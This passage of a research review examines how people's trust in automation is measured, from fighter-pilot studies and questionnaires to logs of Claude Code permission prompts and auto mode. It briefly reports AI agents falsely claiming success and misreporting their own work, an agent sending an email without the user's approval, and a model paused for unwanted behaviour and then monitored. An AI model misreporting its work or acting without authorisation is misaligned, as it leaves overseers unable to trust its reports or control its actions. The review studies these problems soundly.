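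The indicators measure how much a pilot trusts the software but not whether that trust is justified. Highland and colleagues leave it to future work to sort the measured trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), a presentation from the defence contractor SoarTech, shows that this would require comparing the person's belief about the automation's reliability with the automation's real reliability (*p*) and the person's own (*q*). Under this definition, borrowed from Okamura and Yamada, people overtrust the automation if they think it is better than they are when it is actually worse, and undertrust it if they think it is worse when it is actually better. A pilot who overestimates the software but would still do worse by hand therefore doesn't count as overtrusting it, because the software should fly the aircraft either way.

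Estimating *p* turned out to be hard in a dogfight. Taylor describes a prototype display that showed the pilot the probability of winning in the next 30 seconds, which had to be reliable to be useful. The software also reassessed the fight several times a second, faster than a person could follow, so the designers had to slow the display down. Pilots found it useful to see whether the software classified their position as offensive, neutral or defensive, though some wanted to see this only when they were on the defensive.

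Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system for guiding pilots' attention, again in live flights where the autonomy's control of the aircraft was simulated. With the system on, pilots performed better on their other tasks, had a lower workload and reported more trust. The rise in trust is an improvement only if the pilots had previously trusted the autonomy too little. DARPA has since moved on to aircraft that AI agents fly themselves. Modified F-16s took part in autonomy tests in June 2026, and DARPA plans to use them to test several agents in live flight.

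### Trust or overload

A pilot may stop checking the software for lack of time, so infrequent checks don't always show trust. For example, two pilots might each glance at the flight path once a minute. One is handling the battle comfortably and sees no need to look more often, while the other is falling behind and can't spare the attention.

Highland and colleagues' workload measure can help separate these cases. Infrequent checks suggest trust if the workload is moderate and the other task is going well, and overload if the workload is high and the other task is suffering. Wang and Pinto warn that workload is hard to measure, because it depends on the person and the context, and different measures often disagree. Low workload can also make performance worse, so poor results on the other task aren't proof that the pilot had too much to do.

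Pilots' workload also changes during a fight. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, studied how workload depends on factors such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions. Frequent looks out of the window might indicate distrust when the enemy is far away but ordinary caution when it is close. Comparisons of trust should therefore use data from the same phase of the fight.

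A better test is to change one thing at a time. If people check the automation more as soon as their other work gets lighter, overload was holding them back, but if they check more only after seeing it fail, they had been trusting it. The 1993 flight experiments come close to testing both explanations. People detected failures very efficiently when they had no other tasks, so the other tasks were part of the problem. But workload can't be the whole explanation, because the constant group missed far more failures than the variable group, which had the same other tasks. When people were busy, they seem to have limited the attention they gave to each task and given less to automation that behaved predictably.

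The manager's firm could look for the same pattern in its records. If the only time she approves payments without opening the invoices is at the end of the month, when everything arrives at once, she probably needs fewer payments to approve. If she also does it in quiet weeks, having more time for each payment won't help.

### One dangerous command among the permission prompts

Coding agents such as the AI company Anthropic's Claude Code can run commands on a developer's computer and may ask for permission first, so software developers now decide many times a day whether to approve a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled study of how well people use these permission prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of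 one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. The earlier calculations used this figure as the detection rate (0.136). With this many testers, its margin of error is about two percentage points either way. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

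If those rates applied to payments, approval would not be worth the manager's time at any point in the day, because even the early rate is below the roughly 20 percent that payment checks needed in those calculations. At a detection rate of 5 percent, she would also need about 240,000 payments without a visible error, instead of 12,000, to show that the function was reliable enough to leave unchecked.

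There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to other settings. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. An engineer with a live customer database might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted command was meant to be obvious. A wrong account number on an invoice is harder to spot. We can't tell from the study which of these differences matters more.

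Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result describes the group and not any individual. Perhaps a seventh of the testers read every prompt and the rest read none, in which case a firm should choose its approver carefully. Or perhaps every tester read about a seventh of the prompts, in which case the choice would hardly matter. Several planted commands per tester would have distinguished these cases, though the testers might have realized they were being tested.

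The fall from 17 to 5 percent looks like the drift of attention in the flight simulator, but the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the planted command came at a random time or how many testers had seen 50 prompts by then. If it came at a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. A person who rejects prompts at random will stop some dangerous ones by luck. In ordinary use, people reject about 3 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands about that often, those who had seen 50 prompts stopped dangerous ones little more often than they would have by chance. No one recorded where the testers looked, so it's unclear how many failed to read the command and how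 many read it without recognising the danger.

Anthropic published the study to argue for replacing most of these prompts with its own automated check, which it says blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Because Anthropic also chose the commands, the setting and the comparison, an independent replication would be useful, preferably on the testers' own projects. But the basic result is hard to dismiss, since more than six in seven of the professional testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

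If habit is the main cause, showing people fewer prompts should make them better at judging those that remain. The manager might then catch more wrong payments if asked to approve only payments to new suppliers rather than every payment. An experiment could test this by giving some people 10 prompts a day and others 100, with the same number of errors planted in each group's prompts.

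## Questionnaires and scenario studies of trust by function

A manager who approves a payment without opening the invoice may trust the assistant, or she may just be busy. Researchers can't always tell which from records of gaze and approvals, so they also ask people how much they trust a system. The answers depend on the wording, the timing, and whether the question is about the whole system or one of its functions.

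### How questionnaires measure trust

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury built a widely used questionnaire by collecting words that people connect with trust and distrust and grouping them statistically. It has 12 statements, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system", and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) report in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* that later studies supported its validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to, but they object that it isn't based on a theory of trust. A low total therefore doesn't show whether people doubt what a system achieves, how it works, or why its designers built it.

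Cui and colleagues based their questionnaire on those three doubts, which correspond to Lee and See's performance, process and purpose. Answers fell into the three expected groups when people had already used a product, but into only two when they hadn't, and a different set of statements worked best before use. A researcher who subtracts a score before use from a score after use may therefore be comparing two different things. However, Cui and colleagues measured trust before use with products such as highly automated cars, and trust after use with products such as phone navigation, so the products may explain part of the difference.

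These studies left out trust during use, because it's hard to give someone a questionnaire in the middle of a task. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) observes that most earlier studies took a single "snapshot" of trust at the end of an experiment. If a wrong payment cut the manager's trust from 80 to 40, and it recovered to 75 by the end of the month, a snapshot would record only the 75. A quick rating after each payment would show the fall and the recovery.

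Repeated ratings have problems too. The same paper proposes that people adjust their trust partly through outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out, and through contrast with what they have just seen. If contrast matters, the manager might rate a mediocre translation higher after a bad summary than after a good one.

### What a whole-system scale misses about one function

A researcher could adapt the 12 statements by replacing "the system" with "the payments function". But *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines how researchers have used and changed this scale, warns that altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily invalidate it. One statement is that the system has integrity. The manager can judge that for a product and its maker, but it's less clear what integrity would mean for the step that reads an amount off an invoice. She would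 probably think of the vendor, and so give the same answer for the summaries function.

Answers like this make differences between functions hard to measure. A questionnaire's consistency is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people and not noise. (Psychologists usually call this reliability, but it has nothing to do with a function's *p*.) If the scores for two functions vary equally, have a consistency of *a* and correlate with each other at *b*, the consistency of the gap between them is

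(*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

Suppose *a* is 0.89, which is good for a questionnaire. If managers' scores for summaries and payments correlate at 0.5, the consistency of the gap is 0.78. If the questionnaire's statements about the vendor raise the correlation to 0.8, the gap's consistency falls to 0.45, so more than half of the variation in the gap is noise, even though *a* is still 0.89 for each function.

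Asking for one rating per function avoids the irrelevant statements and takes much less time. Rating five functions on the full 12-item scale takes 60 answers, and a bored participant may start giving the same answer to all of them. But a single rating is noisier than an average of 12, and a researcher can't check it against answers to similar questions.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* compared trust ratings for individual predictions with a questionnaire about the whole system in an online study of 418 people in the UK. Each participant saw 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous, from one of five sets with different mixtures of right and wrong predictions. They rated their trust in each prediction from 0 to 100, then answered 30 questions about the whole system. The set explained 6.4 percent of the variation in participants' ratings of the predictions, but only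 0.2 percent of the variation in the whole-system score. Of five background measures, only a participant's general propensity to trust AI predicted the whole-system score. The questionnaire seems to have measured participants' existing attitudes to AI more than their response to the predictions they saw.

The study mainly tested whether people trust a system more accurately if they first learn about its weaknesses. One group saw a good and a bad example and learned that blurring or rotating an image could change the prediction. Its average trust in the predictions was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 in a group that saw no examples. The paper attributes the difference to the disclosure of limitations. But a third group saw a good and a bad example without the warning about blurring and rotation, and its ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the group with the warning,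 so the examples may have mattered as much as the warning.

Trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 predictions, which isn't surprising, because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. The set of predictions explained much more of the variation in calibration than in trust. The paper takes this as a sign that participants noticed differences in quality, but that doesn't follow, because if accuracy differs between the sets, the distance between trust and accuracy will usually differ too, even if nobody notices any errors.

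Researchers have to interpret the score from any trust questionnaire. *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues, 2022) asks what a trust score of 5 out of 7 means, and whether the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. It also questions whether the same score for a self-driving car can mean the same thing when a failure would cause a delay as when it would kill a passenger. The office manager's scores have this problem for every function. The firm cannot tell from a 5 or a 6 whether she thinks payments are more than 99.975 percent reliable. Even a slider from 0 to 100 in whole numbers has no position between 99 and 100. The firm would do better to ask her how many wrong payments she expects in 10,000.

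Benk and colleagues mention models that calculate trust from measurable quantities, such as how much monitoring a person plans to do and how much they stand to lose, but they knew of no study of human-computer interaction that had applied one. Such a model would suit the office assistant, since a manager's plan to check one payment in 50 is a fairly definite sign of how much they trust it with payments.

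### The oxygen masks and the fuel light

In scenario studies, people imagine a failure and then rate their trust in several devices. These studies are cheap, and researchers can use them to study failures that they couldn't cause on a real flight. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight. Some imagined that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that the automation had failed but there was no emergency. The rest imagined the flight without the failure. Everyone then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seat video screen, from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust).

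A second group of 120 people imagined a rental car. For some of them, the low-fuel light came on although the tank was almost full. They rated the light, the cruise control, the backup camera, the power steering and the antilock brakes.

In both scenarios, participants who imagined a failure reported less trust, and Rice and colleagues conclude that distrust spread to the devices that still worked. The size of the drop differed significantly across the five devices. But that test included the failed device (the masks or the fuel light), so the result could be significant only because trust in that device fell most. The plotted averages suggest that the drops also differed among the four working devices, but no test covers only those four.

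In an earlier survey, reported in Winter, Rice and Reid's *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, people who imagined the mask failure also reported less trust in all five devices than people who imagined a normal flight. Winter, Rice and colleagues' *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation* (2016) found a loss of trust across devices in both the aircraft and the car among 782 people from the United States and India.

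Trusting a rental car's brakes less because its fuel light is faulty can be reasonable. The two devices may share no parts, but the same rental company is responsible for both, so a customer who finds one fault has some reason to suspect poor maintenance and knows nothing else about the brakes. Participants in the gauge experiments had more evidence about the other aids because they could watch them work. Rice and colleagues didn't ask people how closely related they thought the devices were, which would have helped to separate an inference about maintenance from a general bad mood.

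Rice and colleagues looked for personal characteristics that predicted the loss of trust. Gender, age, income and education did not. The only significant predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail, which explained 21 percent of the variation in lost trust in the working devices on the aircraft and 18 percent in the car. They suggest that much of the effect may be emotional. However, participants reported these feelings after rating the devices, so someone who had just given five low ratings may have reported stronger feelings to match.

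Each participant also imagined only one version of the story. If average trust in the landing gear is one point lower in the failure group, everyone may have lost one point, or a quarter of the group may have lost four points while the rest lost none. Asking the same people before and after the failure would distinguish these cases, but it would also make the study's purpose more obvious.

### From the masks to the pilots

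Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, gave the oxygen-mask story to 392 people, half from the United States and half from India. Participants rated their trust in the same five devices and in the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance staff and the airline's chief executive. They trusted both the devices and the people less after the failure, and the drop remained significant when Mehta and Rice left the masks out of the analysis. Mehta and Rice conclude that passengers treat the automation and the people as one system.

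Lower ratings for maintenance staff and executives are reasonable, since they may be responsible for faulty masks. It's harder to see why the failure should count against a flight attendant. But we can't tell from the ratings whether participants blamed the crew or just felt worse about the flight.

Mehta and Rice tried to find out by asking how people felt about the situation. Americans' average feeling was 1.16 without the failure and −1.30 with it, a drop of about 2.5 points. Indians' average dropped by about 1.5 points, from 1.03 to −0.51. In the Indian group, imagining the failure had a standardised effect of −0.349 on trust in the working devices, which shrank to −0.178 after the researchers accounted for feelings. Emotion would therefore explain about half of the effect if bad feelings cause distrust. However, the survey measured both at the same time, so distrust could also have caused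 the bad feelings.

Mehta, Dunbar and colleagues (2019) later reversed the direction in *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, asking how passengers' trust in the other people and the devices changes when a crew member makes the mistake. In the office, too, a bad payment might lower the manager's trust in the colleague who chose the assistant, and a colleague's mistake in the payment records might lower her trust in the assistant.

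### Five tasks for a general-purpose agent

In scenario studies, people rate devices they only imagine using. *Assistant or Actor?*, published in July 2026, collected ratings after real use. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used a comparable agent. Each student did five tasks with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they gave seven ratings from 1 to 5, answering questions the researchers had written for the study. The table shows the averages for four of these ratings, with the tasks in the order every student did them.

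| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve actions | Need to verify the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

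Participants trusted the AI least with the email, and significantly less than with every other task except the schedule. They also wanted to approve its actions significantly more for the email than for any other task. Their need to verify results did not differ significantly between tasks.

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. In written comments, all 20 students mentioned this, and 18 wanted a preview. One had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused for human review. The paper calls this "delegation regret", meaning people accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent acted without their authorisation.

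That explanation fits the wish to approve better than it fits the drop in trust. The email had the lowest rating for success, 0.95 points below the average for the other tasks, while trust was 0.78 points below. Students may have trusted the agent less partly because they thought the email was worse. But the wish to approve was about two points higher than for the other tasks. A slightly worse email doesn't easily explain that, especially since students didn't feel a significantly greater need to check the result.

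The paper argues that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, not just because the stakes are high. Its evidence is that students trusted the agent with the assignment check, which had the highest stakes. However, the agent only identified the right file and looked for missing material. The student could still check before submitting anything, so the agent took no irreversible action. In the terms used earlier, an error would have a lower *L* because the student had a chance to catch it. The paper acknowledges that to separate stakes from irreversibility, researchers would have to vary each while keeping the task the same.

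The fixed task order is another weakness. The email was the second task and the first in which the students saw the agent do something outside the computer. They might have been less surprised if it had come last. If the agent had shown a draft first, trust might not have dropped, so the result may reflect this version of OpenClaw more than agents that send email in general.

### Different levels of trust, shared losses

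The students trusted one agent differently for different tasks, while the passengers lost trust in several devices after one failed. These results are compatible because the first study compared trust between tasks and the second compared trust with and without a failure.

Suppose the manager rates her trust in summaries at 90 and in payments at 60. After a wrong payment, the ratings fall to 80 and 40. Her trust differs between the two functions both before and after the error, as it did among the students. Her trust in summaries also falls half as much as her trust in payments, a spillover of 0.5, even though the error was in a payment. A researcher who asked her only once would find that her trust differs between the functions but would miss the spillover.

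*Assistant or Actor?* couldn't measure spillover because the students rated each task once, just after doing it, and never re-rated the deadline search after the unapproved email. Their trust in the next task, the internship comparison, was about as high as in the deadline search, which suggests that the email didn't damage their trust in everything. But the tasks were different, and there was no comparison group because every student had experienced the email.

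The students' ratings do conflict with a stricter version of system-wide trust. Mehta and Rice describe the theory as people assigning a single level of trust to the whole system. If that were true of OpenClaw, the five ratings should have been about equal. The description may fit a row of gauges better, since every aid there does the same job.

*The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies* (Atchley, 2023) tested whether distrust spreads between tasks that look different and do different jobs. Participants supervised three automated tasks, and the one involving animals became less reliable in the second of three blocks. Trust fell only for that task, and attempts to repair it before the third block didn't work. This is only weak evidence that distrust spreads mainly between similar functions, because a coding fault in another task, which used dials, compromised the results.

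An experiment could have participants rate their trust in every function, make one function fail for a random half of them, and then have everyone rate all the functions again. This design could measure both how much people trust each function and how much a failure in one changes their trust in the others.

### Do ratings predict what people do?

Rice and colleagues acknowledge that people might say one thing and do another, but they expect their results to hold because participants' behaviour in the gauge experiments showed system-wide trust. Most of the ratings in these studies cannot be confirmed by behaviour, however, because people have no choice about using the functions they rate. A passenger has no decision to make about the flaps or the landing gear, and the driver of the rental car can stop using the cruise control but not the power steering.

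Studies that measured both ratings and behaviour give mixed results on whether ratings predict behaviour. In Lee's pasteurisation plant, ratings of trust and self-confidence, together with each operator's bias, accounted for most of the variation in how much operators used the automatic controllers. In the lighting experiment by Lopez and colleagues, giving each room its own voice changed the trust ratings but had no significant effect on which rooms' automation people used. Benk and colleagues cite several other studies in which behaviour didn't match self-reports.

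Part of the reason may be that trust ratings alone don't measure how well people think they can do the task themselves, which Lee measured with ratings of self-confidence. A student who can write a good email in two minutes loses little by refusing to delegate it, but one writing in a second language may delegate it despite doubts about the system.

The skin-lesion study can't settle the matter, because participants never had to accept or reject a prediction. Its closest measure to behaviour was participants' estimates of each prediction's accuracy, with a £1.50 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants. These estimates correlated at 0.87 with ratings of trust and at 0.91 with ratings of trustworthiness. People may hardly distinguish trusting a prediction from thinking it is accurate, at least when they have nothing to lose by relying on it. If so, the ratings are useful estimates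 of belief about *p*, but poor evidence of what people would do with a diagnosis of their own.

Wanting to approve an action is also different from checking it carefully. On average, the students rated their wish to approve the email at 4.65 out of 5, but in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, only 13.6 percent of testers rejected a plainly dangerous command. The groups and tasks were different, but a firm shouldn't assume that people who ask for an approval step will use it well.

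The office manager's firm could test whether her trust ratings predict how often she checks. She could rate her trust in payments and summaries separately every Monday, and the firm could count how often she opened the invoices and original messages that week. If she opens more invoices after giving payments a low rating, in weeks with a similar workload, the rating is useful. If she opens one invoice in 20 whatever her rating, the firm should use the count to decide how much protection her approval provides.

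## Records of how people supervise deployed systems

In most of the experiments and surveys, participants lost little or nothing if the automation failed. Developers who use coding agents at work can lose a lot if an agent fails, and the software often logs what they approve, reject and interrupt. These logs record reliance on a larger scale than any laboratory study can, but they are weaker evidence of trust.

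### Automatic approval and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, some from Claude Code and some from agents that other firms built on the company's models. Its analysis of how supervision changes with experience covers Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. By default, Claude Code asked them to approve each action, but they could switch to full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, and those with 750 sessions used it more than 40 percent of the time.

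Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among experienced users. A turn starts when Claude Code begins work on a request and ends when it finishes, when it asks a question or when the user stops it.

Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in users' strategy. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that both interruption rates are low, with even experienced users interrupting fewer than 10 percent of turns.

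The switch to automatic approval could account for the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose users interrupt 1 percent of turns when they approve each step and 21 percent when they don't. If 20 percent of turns run on automatic approval, the overall interruption rate is 5 percent, and if 40 percent do, it is 9 percent. These invented rates fit Anthropic's explanation, but they assume that nobody became more watchful with practice. To check whether users did, an analyst would have to compare new and experienced users within each mode. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release, which the office manager can't do with a payment.

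*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, gives some reason to doubt that people who delegate more also watch more closely. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards. Still, 57 percent of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which is the kind of supervision Anthropic describes.

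People may interrupt an agent for reasons other than distrust. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic found that 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent when the user already had enough help to carry on alone. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, but only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

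Interruptions are also a small part of supervision, so counting only them would miss most of users' objections to an agent's output. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The developers interrupted 4.5 percent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but they objected to the agent's output in 45.7 percent of turns, often by correcting it or reporting a failure.

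### Why a 97 percent approval rate doesn't measure trust

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic interpreted this high rate as a sign that many people were approving by reflex. That may be true, but careful reviewers could produce the same rate.

Suppose 1,000 prompts contain 970 safe commands and 30 dangerous ones. A developer who reads every command and rejects only the dangerous ones approves 97 percent. A developer who reads nothing and rejects 3 percent at random also approves 97 percent, but on average stops only about one of the 30 dangerous commands.

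More generally, let *s* be the share of commands that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous commands that the user rejects, and *f* the share of safe commands that she rejects. Then

rejection rate = *sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*

The log contains only the rejection rate, so an analyst can't work out *d* without knowing *s* and *f*. But *d* can't be greater than the rejection rate divided by *s*. If 10 percent of the commands were dangerous, a developer who rejected 3 percent of prompts could have stopped at most 30 percent of the dangerous ones. If only one command in 1,000 was dangerous, she could have stopped anywhere from none to all of them. The study of 1,053 testers avoided this problem by planting a command that the researchers knew was dangerous.

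Approval rates also don't measure how serious an error would be, so they can't show whether a developer who approves without reading is making a sensible choice.

The 97 percent also leaves out commands that ran without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. About 5 percent of users allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had rules nearly as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission checks. The most permissive users therefore contribute few or no prompts to the record. Counting every command they let run would raise the approval rate above 97 percent.

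### Differences between plans, commands and tasks

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users rejected 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic treats the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. However, a plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If each plan has 16 steps and a user has an independent 3 percent chance of objecting to each step, she will reject about 39 percent of plans. She could therefore be paying no more attention to each step of a plan than to each command.

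There is better evidence that people care more about what an agent does than how it does it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. The gap is large, but the exact shares are uncertain because a model identified the decisions and classified who had made them.

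A rejection can also be hard to interpret. If the office manager blocks a payment, she might want the assistant to correct the amount or not to pay that supplier at all, and a single "reject" button would record both in the same way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach.

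To compare functions, Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities. In testing, 53 percent of developers gave agents high autonomy, compared with 34 percent in planning. But differences between activities explained only 2.1 percent of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6 percent.

The 2.1 percent reflects only the differences that developers have in common, so each developer may still trust an agent more with some activities than with others. If half of them trusted an agent with tests but not documentation, and the other half did the reverse, the two activities would have the same average even though every developer distinguished sharply between them. The remaining 70.3 percent of the variation includes both these personal differences and measurement error, which Wu and colleagues couldn't separate.

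The developers varied their scrutiny somewhat by type of action. For example, 36 percent often let agents use the internet or connected tools without close review, while 21 percent often let them read passwords or other sensitive files without it. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code weren't significantly less likely than the others to let actions through. Among them, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others.

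Public records of software projects show which kinds of agent work people accept. An agent proposes a change in a "pull request", and the project's maintainers either merge it into the shared code or don't. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 of these requests. Maintainers merged 71 percent of them overall, and 84 percent of those for documentation. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found acceptance rates of 82 percent for documentation and 66 percent for new features. This second paper suggests that agents may do better on well-structured tasks, but also that maintainers may review documentation less strictly. The two studies report very different rates for one agent, GitHub Copilot (43 and 68 percent), so acceptance rates seem to depend heavily on which requests researchers include.

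Acceptance also depends on who is judging. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' fixes for performance problems and found that a project's record of merging agents' work helped to predict whether it would merge the next fix. Each additional 10 percentage points in the project's past merge rate multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1.3. Maintainers who have had good results may trust agents more, but agents may also produce better fixes for some projects than for others. The merge record alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

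### How a new default changes the records

When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) appeared in March, the default settings required users to approve every file write and shell command. Auto mode replaces most of these approvals with an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

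These changes make older and newer records hard to compare. In the example with 1,000 commands, suppose the automated check lets 900 of the safe ones through and refers the remaining 70 safe and 30 dangerous commands to the developer. If she reads them all carefully, her approval rate falls from 97 to 70 percent, although she is as careful as before. A developer who rejects 3 percent at random still approves 97 percent. The approval rate would then be more informative, because dangerous commands would make up a much larger share of the prompts. In practice, however, Claude Code usually tries a safer route after a block instead of asking, so there may be too few prompts to analyse.

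The default also affects what can be inferred from a user's choice of mode. Before August, users had to change a setting to stop approving each step, and changing it was at least weak evidence that they were willing to rely on the agent. A new user who stays in auto mode may never have thought about it, so switching back to manual approval is now the more informative choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, for instance by making a capable agent consult its user before every action. A rise in autonomy after a change of default may therefore reflect the company's decision more than its users' trust.

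To support the change, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But the comparison depends on how often the system flagged each kind of session. If it had flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 5 percent of auto mode sessions, harm in flagged sessions would have affected about 0.06 percent of all manual sessions and 0.12 percent of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have had the higher rate. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

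OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a model built for long-running work after observing unwanted behaviour, then restored limited access with a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them. Because this access was conditional on monitoring, it isn't evidence that the company would trust the model to work unmonitored.

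### Where drivers look and when they take over

Cars can provide a more direct record of attention, because a camera can show where the driver is looking. Naturalistic driving studies, which record people on their ordinary trips, let researchers compare a driver's gaze while assistance is on with their gaze after it disengages. However, a difference in gaze may not reflect a difference in trust. Drivers may use assistance mostly on easy roads, where they would look away more often anyway. They also have to steer after it disengages, so they may look at the road more even if they trust the system as much as before.

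*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* recorded gaze on public roads but wasn't a naturalistic study. A "wizard" driver in the car stood in for the automation, and the researchers told participants that this person was there as a safety precaution. Participants sometimes looked away from the road for a long time, possibly because they felt safe with another driver present. All participants were Volvo employees, and the study recommends using naturalistic data to find out whether the results hold for other drivers. Gaze after a take-over request is also a limited measure of trust, because the request is itself an instruction to pay attention.

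Studies of partial automation on real roads have found different effects on drivers' attention. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, an interview study of Tesla drivers, cites several studies in which drivers took their eyes off the road, but also one by Stapel and colleagues that found no substantial difference from manual driving. Its own interviewees described complacency with Autopilot, including one case of driving 44 miles without looking up. The study found no such evidence for FSD Beta, a more ambitious system that was still in testing. Tesla made both systems, so drivers' attention seems to have depended on the system and not just the brand. If FSD Beta behaved less predictably, this would fit the flight-simulator result that people monitor better when reliability varies, but the interviews can't establish the cause.

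A disengagement, in which the driver or the car ends automated driving, resembles an interruption of a coding agent and is just as hard to interpret. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* used interviews with Tesla drivers to identify 35 kinds of reasons for disengaging. Seventeen concerned the driver's perception of the automation, and others concerned the driver's own state, other people, or situations the automation couldn't handle. A count of disengagements doesn't show whether the driver distrusted the car or the car had reached its limits.

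### Intentions, unnoticed errors and missing users

Usage logs don't record why people act. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue. The time a person spends on each approval would help a little, but a long pause could mean the person was reading carefully or taking a phone call.

An error that nobody notices leaves the same record as a correct output. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 cases in which an agent departed from what a developer wanted. They counted a case only if the developer objected in the conversation, which excluded cases where the developer silently rejected the work, corrected the code by hand or missed the mistake. The overall rate of counted cases declined over time, which could mean that agents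 improved or that developers noticed fewer mistakes. In 23 percent of the cases, the agent misreported its own work, for example by falsely claiming success. Developers who believed such a claim would have had no reason to object.

The share of agents' work that users accept is ambiguous in the same way. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65 percent of what agents produced in sessions where the agents wrote nearly all the committed code, compared with 56 percent in sessions where people and agents shared the writing. They note that the agents' output may have been better in the first group of sessions, or users may have examined it less.

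People who stop using a system no longer appear in its records. Anthropic found that novices gave up without writing any code in 19 percent of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Some sessions may never enter a dataset. The average success rating in SWE-chat was 73.2 out of 100, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 65.9 if abandoned sessions missing from the data made up 10 percent of all sessions and each scored zero.

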